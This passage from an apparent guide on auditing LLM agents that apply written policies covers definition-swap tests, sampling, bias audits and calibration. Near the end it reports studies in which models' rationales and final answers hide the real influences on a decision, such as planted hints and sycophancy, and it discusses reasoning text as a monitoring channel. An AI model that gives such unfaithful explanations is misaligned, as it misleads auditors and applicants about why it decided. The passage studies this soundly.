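A model may not apply the criteria it is given, even if they are well written. A language model was trained on many news reports that use the word "rally", so it will often label a rally correctly even without a definition. A high score on ordinary cases therefore can't show that the definitions had any effect.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, a study from Pennsylvania State University, found a way to tell whether a model follows the definitions it is given or relies on what the label names usually mean. They took a codebook, a list of labels with a definition for each, and moved every definition to a different label. The definition of a march might now appear under "rally". If human coders had labelled a news report "march", a model that follows the supplied definitions should answer "rally", while a model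 that relies on the usual meanings will still answer "march". The team counted any other valid label as following neither.

They used three collections of political texts: news reports of US protests, with 8 categories; reports of political violence in Pakistan, with 12; and sentences from party manifestos, with 49. From each they took 1,000 documents and tried ten different rearrangements of the definitions. These are the average results for Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download:

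| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Another label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

On protest events, Mistral's answers matched the original label about five times as often as the moved definition. Picking one of the eight labels at random would match the moved definition 12.5 per cent of the time, so Mistral's 10.75 per cent is no evidence that it partly followed the definition. For the other two collections, random picks would match about 8 and 2 per cent of the time, slightly below Mistral's results.

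Mistral gave a large share of other labels at least partly because it was not very good at these tasks. Even with every definition in its proper place, its F1 score was 0.64 on protests, 0.55 on violence and 0.42 on manifestos. A model that often misclassifies texts will often give neither the new label nor the old one.

A bigger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did only somewhat better in a smaller test with 200 documents and one rearrangement. It followed the moved definition in 24.5 per cent of both the protest and the violence reports, and kept the original label in 57 per cent of the protest reports and 45 per cent of the violence reports. It never followed the moved definition on the manifestos.

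These results don't transfer directly to a bank or an insurer. Mishra and colleagues tested open-weight models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, on English political texts. Newer and larger commercial models may well follow definitions better. The instruction was also unnatural, and a careful human assistant who found the definition of a march under the heading "rally" might suspect a typing error and ignore it. The team only moved existing definitions between labels, while an organisation that revises its policy usually keeps the labels and moves the boundary between them.

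An operator can use its own old files to test whether the agent applies a changed limit. Suppose the bank from the first section considers raising its ownership limit from 25 to 30 per cent. It finds 40 old files in which an unnamed person holds between 25 and 30 per cent, and runs them under the new text in a test copy of the system. All 40 should change from flag to clear. If the agent clears only 31, it may still be applying the old limit to the other nine. This is quite possible, since 25 per cent is a common threshold in ownership rules and will have appeared many times in the model's training data. The bank should also run files with holdings well above 30 per cent. These should stay flagged, and if some don't, the agent has become more lenient in general.

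Another easy check is to rerun the reference set with only the label names and no definitions. On protest events, Mistral scored 0.65 with the names alone and 0.64 with the full codebook, so the definitions did not measurably help. On political violence, the codebook raised its score from 0.44 to 0.55.

A label's name can influence a model even when the prompt defines the label differently. If Fox had given ChatGPT a narrow definition of DEI, it might still have relied on the many other things people mean by the term. When a definition departs from common usage, a generic name such as "condition 10 met" is probably safer than "youth project". But the generic name needs testing too, because Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing informative names with generic ones changed performance substantially.

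### Old decisions in the training data and the examples

Organisations often try to improve a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own past decisions. The Penn State team fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three collections, using between 4,710 and 20,978 human-labelled texts, and then repeated the swap test.

Fine-tuning raised the ordinary scores in all six combinations of model and collection, but it also made the models keep the original label more often in all six, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Their use of the moved definitions improved only for Llama on the manifestos, where it rose by 2 points while the rate of keeping the original label rose by almost 5. It fell for both models on protest events and showed no reliable change in the other three combinations. A manager who saw only the ordinary scores would conclude that the model had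 learned the policy. It may instead have learned the old decisions, which would make it harder to adapt when the policy changed.

Examples in the prompt have a similar effect, and far more agents use them. They are usually chosen by retrieval, in which software searches a bank of past cases for those most similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt with their labels. In the Penn State tests, 20 retrieved examples raised Mistral's F1 on political violence from 0.55 to 0.77, and eight examples raised it from 0.40 to 0.55 on the manifestos. The gain on protest events was small.

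Much of this gain required no understanding of the codebook. The team compared Mistral with a few lines of code that returned the most common label among the same retrieved examples. On the test texts, the code achieved 93 per cent of the improvement on political violence and 75 per cent on the manifestos. The model was most useful when the retrieved examples had competing labels, which are also the cases where an organisation most needs judgment.

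The next experiment changed the labels on the retrieved examples but not their texts. Although the prompt still contained the original, correct definitions, F1 on political violence fell from 0.77 to 0.46 for Mistral and from 0.81 to 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. The definitions offset only a little of the damage from the changed labels.

The reverse experiment is closer to a change of policy. The team reassigned the definitions but left the old labels on the examples, and Mistral scored 0.37 on political violence when judged against the new definitions. When the team relabelled the examples to match, the score doubled to 0.74. The gap was wider when every definition received a different label. Mistral's average scores were then between 0.02 and 0.03 with the old examples and between 0.49 and 0.70 with the relabelled ones.

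If the bank raises the threshold in the criteria from 25 to 30 per cent, it also needs to update the examples in the prompt. A file with a 27 per cent holding and the label "flag" would now contradict the criteria, and the Penn State results suggest that the agent will often follow the example instead. The bank should store each example with the version of the criteria used to label it. It can then find the examples that a change affects and remove them until someone has relabelled them.

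When a model keeps applying the ordinary meaning of a word, a few well-chosen examples labelled under the new definition will probably correct this better than another paragraph of explanation. Mishra and colleagues did not study the effect of a single mislabelled example among many correct ones, so it remains unclear how much harm one outdated example can do.

### Wording, layout and length

Palla and colleagues warned that an agent's labels can change with features of the prompt such as the order of its sections or whether exceptions appear in a list. People who write policy manuals never think about these features.

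In the Penn State results, adding a plain list of the 49 label names to a manifesto prompt that already contained retrieved examples lowered Mistral's F1 from 0.56 to 0.52, even though the list was accurate. On protest events the same addition made hardly any difference. A longer prompt also did worse in one comparison without examples, where Mistral scored 0.42 with the 30 manifesto definitions most relevant to each sentence and 0.38 with all 49. The team found this difference on the texts it used for development but no significant difference on the test texts, so it is weak evidence for shorter prompts.

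These numbers don't establish a general rule about layout, and a format that suits one model may not suit its successor, so the operator has to measure the effect. Suppose an agent labels 100 reference cases twice under identical criteria, and three labels differ between the runs because of randomness. The operator then changes the criteria from paragraphs to bullet points, leaves the wording alone, and finds that 12 labels differ from the first run. Around nine of those changes are probably due to the layout. With numbers this small, the operator should repeat both comparisons a few times before drawing conclusions.

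Examining the cases that changed is more useful than counting them. If most of them depend on the same phrase, the phrase is ambiguous and the drafters can fix it. If they have nothing in common, the model may be too unstable for the task, and revising the text further is unlikely to help much.

Even punctuation can matter when a policy moves from a manual into a prompt. For example, a manual may allow late applications "in cases of illness or bereavement, with the director's approval". A human clerk knows from experience whether the approval is also needed for illness. The prompt should list illness and bereavement on separate lines and say whether each one needs the director's approval.

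### When people would make an exception

Suppose a foundation stops accepting applications at noon. Its website fails at 11:40 and recovers at 12:10, and a youth theatre's proposal arrives at 12:14. The proposal is late under the written rule, but most programme officers would accept it without much thought, and many would be embarrassed to reject it.

Language models tend to apply policies more strictly than people do. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared the decisions of models and people in situations where following a policy exactly makes little sense. Even models that were good at reasoning kept to the policy much more rigidly. Prompts that described ethical frameworks did not solve the problem, and asking the models to reason step by step helped only slightly. Fine-tuning on human decisions worked much better, provided that the training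 data included people's explanations as well as their choices.

The Penn State audit gave familiar labels unfamiliar meanings, and the models ignored the new meanings and kept to the familiar ones. In this study, the policy was easy to understand, and the question was whether to depart from it. The results seem to conflict, but the same model could plausibly apply a familiar rule too rigidly and an unfamiliar one hardly at all.

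The remedies also conflict. Fine-tuning taught models to make exceptions in one study but made them follow old labels more closely in the other. An organisation with a stable policy and a good record of explained exceptions might try fine-tuning. It is riskier for one that rewrites its criteria every year, because the model may keep applying the old criteria.

A safer approach is to write down the exceptions that people already make. The foundation could add a rule that it accepts a proposal up to 24 hours late if its website was down in the hour before the deadline. Code can check how late the proposal was and whether the website was down. If the list of exceptions grows long, the *SafePyramid* results are a good reason to have the agent judge one rule at a time.

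No list will be complete, so the agent also needs a way to report circumstances that the rule does not account for. After each adverse label, it could answer a separate question: "Does the file describe an unusual event that might make this result unreasonable?" If it answered yes, the case would go to a person, and the label would stay unchanged in the meantime.

Letting the agent grant the exception itself would be risky. Applicants would soon learn which hardships work, and those who write well would gain an advantage over those who don't. Two people in the same position might get different results because only one thought to mention a broken website. A programme officer can be unfair in the same ways, but the foundation can at least ask the officer to apply an exception to everyone else it fits. If an outage delayed one proposal, it probably delayed others, and someone should look for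 them.

### The case for and against policy as prompt

Policy as prompt means giving a model the written policy instead of training it on labelled examples. The policy is quick to edit, the method needs few labelled cases, and people who know the subject can write the rule themselves without waiting for an engineer to build a dataset. The operator can also publish the policy, and outsiders with access to the same model can run test cases against the published text.

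The main objection is that the published criteria may not be what decides the cases. In the Penn State tests, label names and old examples often had more influence than the definitions. If that happens here, the public would learn little from the criteria about how cases are decided. This is a serious objection, but an operator can test whether it applies by changing the definitions. If the labels then change where they should and nowhere else, the agent is applying the criteria.

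Policy as prompt also makes it very easy for one person to make policy. Fox's entire criterion was a single question. To train a classifier for the same purpose, DOGE would have needed people to label hundreds of grants, and one of them would probably have asked what DEI meant or why the whaling museum was on the list. Labelling is tediously slow, but the delay gives people time to object. An organisation that skips it needs another check, such as requiring a second person to approve every change to the criteria after seeing which cases it affects.

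Palla and colleagues also worry that the technology may start to shape the policy. The rewritten grant condition above has this fault. It counts people because they are easy to count, and it rejects a teachers' course that might do more for young people than any skate park. The foundation may decide that a clear rule is worth this loss, but it should make that choice openly, and not because the agent's labels were more consistent when the condition excluded the teachers.

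How well the method suits a policy depends mostly on how much of the policy people can put into words. It suits ownership limits, deadlines and age ranges, but not artistic merit, because experienced judges often agree on which proposals are good while giving quite different reasons. An agent given a written definition of merit will probably favor proposals that use the right vocabulary. The foundation would do better to keep its human panel for conditions like merit and use the agent to check the rest of the form.

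## Measuring errors before the agent is used

Suppose the bank from the first section is satisfied that its agent follows the ownership rule and wants to run it over 10,000 existing business customers. Of these, 200 have a hidden owner and should be flagged, though the bank doesn't know that yet. The agent misses 10 per cent of the customers it should flag and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

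| | Agent flags | Agent clears |
|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Should be cleared (9,800) | 490 | 9,310 |

The agent labels 9,490 of the 10,000 customers correctly, so its vendor can truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. But only 180 of the 670 customers it flags, or 27 per cent, have a hidden owner. A manager who hears the accuracy figure will probably expect most flags to be right.

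The base rate is the share of cases that should be flagged, here 2 per cent. If the vendor had tested the same agent on files with a base rate of 20 per cent, 82 per cent of its flags would have been right. A buyer should therefore ask for both error rates and the base rate of the test files, then redo the table with the base rate of its own files.

### How many cases to label

The bank estimates the error rates from a reference set of cases that qualified people have carefully labelled. To estimate a rate p to within a margin of error m, it needs about 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m² cases, where 1.96 is the usual value for 95 per cent confidence. For a missed-flag rate of 10 per cent and a margin of 3 points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 cases. All 385 have to be customers who should be flagged, because only their flags can be missed. Only one file in 50 belongs to such a customer,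 so a random sample would need about 19,000 files, almost twice as many as the bank has.

Oversampling reduces the number of files the bank has to label. The bank first sorts its files with a crude test, such as whether any shareholder is a company registered abroad. Suppose 1,000 files have this warning sign and 9,000 don't. The bank labels all 1,000 files with the sign and a random 900 of the rest, so each of those 900 represents ten files.

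| | Warning sign | No warning sign | No warning sign × 10 | Estimate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Should be flagged | 160 | 4 | 40 | 200 |
| Of these, agent clears | 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Should be cleared | 840 | 896 | 8,960 | 9,800 |
| Of these, agent flags | 310 | 18 | 180 | 490 |

The multiplication by ten is called reweighting. Without it, the bank would report a missed-flag rate of 7 per cent (11 out of 164), which is too low, and a false-positive rate of 19 per cent (328 out of 1,736), which is nearly four times too high.

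This sample is weak because half of the estimated misses come from a single file. If the 900 files had happened to include two misses instead of one, the estimated missed-flag rate would be 15 per cent, and with none it would be 5 per cent. The bank should label more files without the warning sign before relying on the result. It also shouldn't use the agent's own labels as the crude test, because every missed flag would then fall in the group the bank samples at the lower rate.

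### Two people label each file

Two investigators label the 1,900 files without seeing each other's labels or the agent's. Suppose both flag 140 files, the first alone flags another 30, the second alone flags another 20, and both clear the remaining 1,710. They agree on 97 per cent of the files, but this figure has the same fault as the vendor's 95 per cent, because most files are obvious clears.

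Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two investigators flagged files at random, each as often as they do now, they would agree on 84.14 per cent of them. Kappa is therefore (0.9737 − 0.8414) / (1 − 0.8414), or 0.83. This is good, but the investigators still disagreed on 50 of the 190 files that at least one of them flagged.

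A senior investigator settles the 50 disputes and writes down the reason for each. Here she upholds 24 of the flags, which gives the 164 in the table. Any criteria that caused a dispute because they were unclear go back to the drafters. The bank should keep a list of the disputed files, because an agent that errs only on these files is making mistakes that the bank's investigators also make.

Labellers can agree closely and still be wrong. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had three physicians decide how urgently the patients in 60 invented cases needed care. The physicians agreed closely (kappa 0.90), but all three worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, later ran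 the same cases through other models and had a physician on the team review some of the answers. For 15 answers where the physician disagreed with the official label or with the models doing the scoring, the physician's own urgency rating matched the official label only six times. The team had picked difficult answers, so this result doesn't show how often the labels are wrong overall.

### Why several models can't replace the labellers

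Three models can agree on a wrong answer, so a unanimous vote is not a reliable substitute for labelling the 1,900 files twice, even though double labelling is expensive for the bank. Suppose each model misses 10 per cent of hidden owners. All three would miss the same owner in only one of 1,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but in 100 of 1,000 if they all misread the same files. The bank can't tell from their agreement which is happening. Shared mistakes are quite likely among models trained on much of the same text, and the four models in Rhodes's test tended to err in the same direction.

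Fraile Navarro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to convert written medical advice into one of four levels of urgency. The two models agreed on 13 of 24 deliberately difficult answers. The physician's label matched both models on only 4 of the 23 answers that could be compared. The team followed up 15 cases by asking the physician only what the advice recommended, not whether it was appropriate. In all 15, at least one model had read the advice correctly. Models seem better at reading what a document recommends than at deciding what it should have recommended. The bank could use disagreement between models to find files to review again, but the labels have to come from people or known outcomes.

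### When the labels are biased or the outcome comes late

Human labels can be biased. *AI Triage in Primary Care* describes health algorithms that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithms underestimated how urgently they needed care. An agent tested against such labels would score 100 per cent if it reproduced them all, including the biased ones.

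The bank's old decisions could have a similar fault if its investigators looked harder at customers with foreign names. The bank should have people relabel the files from the evidence, with nationality hidden unless the criteria require it. It can also test the labellers by giving two of them the same file under different names. If the labels depend on the name, the bank needs to correct that before it measures the agent.

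Outcomes such as a court finding are often better evidence than opinions, but the bank discovers hidden owners mainly among the customers it investigates. It therefore needs to investigate a random sample of the customers it would otherwise have cleared.

Outcomes may also take years to appear, so the bank can't treat a customer with no known problem after three months as confirmed clear. It can test the agent on customers who joined several years ago, provided that the agent's tools return the records as they stood at the time. Otherwise the agent may find later evidence, such as a news report of the owner's arrest, and its score will be misleadingly high. For recent customers, the bank has to start with human labels and compare them with outcomes as they become known.

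### Limits set before the first run

Before anyone sees a result, the bank should write down which results would stop the launch, because people who have spent months on a project can find reasons to accept almost any error rate. It should base these limits on the consequences of the results. For example, if an investigator needs two hours per flag, 670 flags take 1,340 hours. A team with only 1,000 hours can't use this agent, however few owners it misses.

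The limits should also allow for the margin of error. Suppose the bank requires the upper end of the range for missed flags to be below 15 per cent. An agent that misses 10 per cent of 385 true flags has a range of 7 to 13 per cent and passes. With only 100 true flags, the same miss rate gives a range of 4 to 16 per cent, so the agent fails until the bank labels more files. Published tests often omit the margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

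The bank should set a separate limit on how many files the agent may defer, because an agent that defers every hard file will make few errors on the rest. If the agent fails and the bank rewrites the criteria to fix the mistakes, the bank needs to use new files for the retest.

### Running the agent more than once

One run is not enough to measure an agent's errors, since the same agent can label the same file differently the next time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Instability Floors*, 2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. The agent's yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of comparisons between pairs of identical runs. The figure was 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no written criteria. The overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per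 cent across six models from five companies.

Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove chance from the model's choice of words, eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models the team ran on its own machines. A model hosted by an outside company still varied.

Other studies found almost no variation. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran five models five times at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of their scores never exceeded 0.008. However, these were total scores, which can stay the same while individual labels change in both directions. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), two rounds of sorting German survey answers gave identical results for Mistral NeMo and nearly identical results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Agents also vary in how they use tools, which a simple sorting task does not involve. Yagubyan (2026),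 in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that repeated runs mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency of 0.87, but were less consistent in the details they entered, at 0.69. The bank's agent might search the registry every time but spell Ostrey Holdings differently from run to run.

The bank could run the reference set five times, report the average error rates, and list every file whose label changed. It should also look at files the agent gets wrong every time. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten times on each of 200 factual questions. Accuracy was 82 to 87 per cent on questions where an agent took at most two different routes to its answers, and 41 to 65 per cent where it took four or more. But the agents were consistently wrong on 5.5 to 10 per cent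 of the questions.

Voting over several runs can make an agent more consistent without making it much more accurate. In the clinical study, voting over five runs removed 39 per cent of the disagreement. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved Mehta's accuracy by at most 2 points.

### Whether to believe the agent's confidence

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 90 per cent of the cases where it claims to be 90 per cent sure. Studies disagree about how well calibrated current models are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong link between confidence and accuracy, although confidence fell too little as questions became harder. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its own answers was largely unrelated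 to whether they were correct.

Calibration is worst on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered only 16 to 29 per cent of a difficult test correctly, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Of the 15 leading models that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Calibration can also vary by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11 per cent of the time in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin.

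Mehta tested how well an agent's stated confidence identified its wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55 for the three models. Disagreement between runs did better, at 0.65 to 0.74.

These studies used mostly general knowledge and exam questions, so the bank has to check calibration on its own files. It should do this separately for flags and clears. If the agent reported 95 per cent confidence in every label, it would look well calibrated overall, because 95 per cent of its labels are right. But 99.8 per cent of its clears are right and only 27 per cent of its flags are. If the bank used this confidence figure to decide which cases go to a person, it would greatly overestimate how reliable the flags are.

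### Errors by type of case

An average can also hide one type of case that the agent handles badly. Suppose 150 of the bank's 200 hidden owners hold their shares through companies and 50 through trusts. If the agent misses 3 of the first group (2 per cent) and 17 of the second (34 per cent), its overall missed-flag rate is 10 per cent.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. On cases with one correct level of urgency, its accuracy was 93 per cent for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77 per cent for those who should see one within two days. It was only 35 per cent for those who could stay at home and 48 per cent for emergencies. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it did not send the patient to an emergency department.

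The 64 responses came from only four case descriptions, which covered two conditions. Each description had 16 versions that differed in details such as race and sex. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service made no such error. Repeating one case with small changes is a good way to test the effect of those changes, but it provides little evidence about emergencies in general.

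The answer format also affected the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave an asthma case to five models 25 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care when it had to answer by choosing a letter, and always did when it could write freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The bank should therefore test its agent with the same prompt, tools and answer format it will use on customers.

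### Differences between groups

To compare groups, the bank calculates both error rates for each one. If a tenth of its customers are foreign nationals, with the same base rate as everyone else, only about 20 of the 200 hidden owners will be in that group. A missed-flag rate of 10 per cent would then have a margin of error of 13 points, which is too wide to be useful. The false-positive rate would be based on 980 customers and have a margin of about 1.4 points, so the bank can compare false-positive rates between groups long before it can compare missed-flag rates.

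Sometimes an organisation doesn't know which group a person belongs to. US lenders aren't allowed to collect protected characteristics such as race from applicants for loans other than mortgages, so the audit in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) had to estimate them. The audit found that a financial company's conventional algorithm could produce racial and gender disparities even though its rules looked neutral.

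Another method is to submit the same file twice and change only the name. This needs no correct labels, but it can miss a disparity that comes from the evidence, such as a registry that holds poorer records for some countries. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured names associated with white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. None of the later models significantly favoured these names, and several favoured names associated with Black applicants, by as much as 3 points. The 2023 model also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

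*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no reliable difference by race or ethnicity in how five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, handled hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. To learn how small a disparity they could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured a large one accurately but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured.

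The medical results conflict. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 sociodemographic versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on 2,280 versions of real triage records. They found differences by sex that were larger in some racial groups.

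Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no difference by race or sex that remained significant after correction in 1,386 comparisons across 24 configurations of 17 models. The choice of configuration mattered far more. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses under one configuration and 93 per cent under another. A null result can come from a small sample. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant racial difference in undertriage, but their data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer errors for Black patients to 14 points more.

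People also differ in how they write. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had models rewrite 1,000 consumer complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a system called Jev then chose the remedies. Styles associated with older, college-educated and wealthier people did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. A report on group averages alone would miss that two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time.

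Name tests have to allow for labels that change even when the agent reruns the same file. Suppose the bank changes the names on 1,000 files and 80 labels change, but about 80 also change when it reruns the files untouched. The total is no evidence of bias, but bias could still be present. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a name's effect on the chance of a flag adds only its square to the expected share of changed labels, so a 4-point effect adds 0.16 of a percentage point. The bank should count the changes in each direction. If 60 of the 80 labels changed from clear to flag under a foreign name and 20 changed from flag to clear, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

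The test is harder to set up when the agent looks things up. If the bank changes J. Marsh's name only on the application, the registry search will find no such director, and the agent may flag the file for that reason, so the bank needs a test copy of the registry with the name changed too.

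## Explaining an individual decision

Error rates describe an agent's work over thousands of files, but Tarn Valley Imports wants to know about its own file. When the bank refuses the account, at least three people may ask why, and an answer that satisfies one can be useless to the others.

J. Marsh, the director, needs to know which facts and which rule decided the case, and what would change the result. In this case, R. Pell holds 28 per cent, the limit is 25, and a signed transfer form would change the result. The investigator who reviews the flag needs evidence to check, such as the registry extract, the accountant's letter and a list of the agent's searches. Whether this material helps reviewers catch errors is a separate question. An auditor needs proof that Pell's 28 per cent holding caused the flag. The agent might have reacted to a foreign-sounding name and then cited the holding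 as its reason. Neither Marsh nor the investigator would notice, because Pell does hold 28 per cent and that is over the limit.

The auditor is asking about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually produced the decision rather than just sounding plausible. A rationale can be accurate without being faithful if it correctly states that Pell holds 28 per cent but the agent did not use that fact. A faithful rationale can also reveal an appalling reason, for example that the agent flagged a customer for having a foreign name.

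### The agent's rationale

The rationale is the easiest explanation to obtain because the agent writes one anyway, but it does not necessarily describe the calculation that produced the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says such explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. It adds that bias, invention or a tendency to please the user can lead a model to give coherent but misleading reasons.

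A rationale can still contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much, assuming that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a short profile, for example of a patient with chest pain, answered a yes-or-no question about it and explained the answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a real profile that differed in one or two features, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The team used 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictor models.

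The score is the share of the possible improvement in a predictor's accuracy that the explanation delivers: (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it). If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Averages by subject ranged from 6 per cent for moral dilemmas to 43 per cent for diabetes.

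Random variation explains part of the shortfall, because nobody can fully predict a model that changes its answers between runs. Qwen3-32B scored 36 per cent, and even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the score fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some information about their own workings, which seems reasonable. But explanations from a model that had not made the decision still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what an observer learns from a rationale may therefore be what any sensible reader would have guessed from the case and the label.

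For the strongest models, about 6 to 8 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation looks sound by itself, and a reader would need the second case to see that GPT-5.2 applied the principle inconsistently.

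### Reasoning text

Many models write reasoning text, also called chain of thought, before they answer. In principle, this text is better evidence of how the model chose a label than a rationale written afterwards, because it comes before the label. Researchers have tested it in two main ways.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints towards particular answers, such as a user's opinion or information the model was not supposed to have. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged it. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a similar earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues (2025) found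 rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

These rates are approximate because it isn't always clear what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Newer models also follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to judge.

Young's most worrying result for anyone who sends explanations to applicants is that the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint far more often than the final answers did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. A lender that keeps only the final rationale may discard the only text in which the agent mentioned the real influence.

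The other test is whether the answer depends on the individual steps of the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks that included labelling short reviews as positive or negative. In most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary to the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of the six tasks but only 24 per cent on medical questions.

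A written step can be accurate even if the label doesn't depend on it. A reader who sees at once that a review is hostile might list three accurate reasons, and deleting one wouldn't change the reader's judgment. These results show that the written steps often don't affect the label, which is a problem for an auditor but less of a problem for an investigator who only wants to know where to look.

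Reasoning text can also contain inventions. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, its model for applying a written policy, can include wording that does not reflect the policy it received. A reviewer who reads that "section 4 excludes applicants under 21" should therefore look up section 4. OpenAI did not directly train the model's reasoning text, because it wants to see how the model reasons about a policy. Developers now rely on reasoning text as one way to monitor their models, and OpenAI has joined other laboratories in asking the industry to consider how its choices affect that use. The text is still not dependable enough to be the only evidence for a decision.

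### Feature attribution and the lending study

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number that measures how far it pushed the result in one direction. SHAP, the method in the CredWise prototype, gets this number by comparing results with and without each part. To find out how two documents affected the Tarn Valley flag, the bank could run the file many times with each combination of the documents and count how often each combination is flagged.

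| Documents in the file | Runs that end in a flag |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Registry record only | 90% |
| Accountant's letter only | 10% |
| Both | 70% |

Adding the registry record raises the figure by 70 points without the letter and by 60 with it, so SHAP gives the record the average, +65. Adding the letter lowers the figure by 10 points without the record and by 20 with it, so the letter gets −15. These two averages add up to 50, the difference between the figure for an empty file and the figure for a file with both documents.

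The number of combinations doubles with every document, reaching 1,024 for ten documents, so practical software tries only a sample. Removing a document can also produce a file unlike any real one, and an agent may fetch the missing record again unless the bank blocks the search. The result is also hard to turn into a reason. A score of +65 shows that the registry record mattered, but Marsh would learn nothing from it about the 25 per cent limit. *ACT* cites critics who argue that SHAP and similar methods often fail to capture a model's true reasoning.

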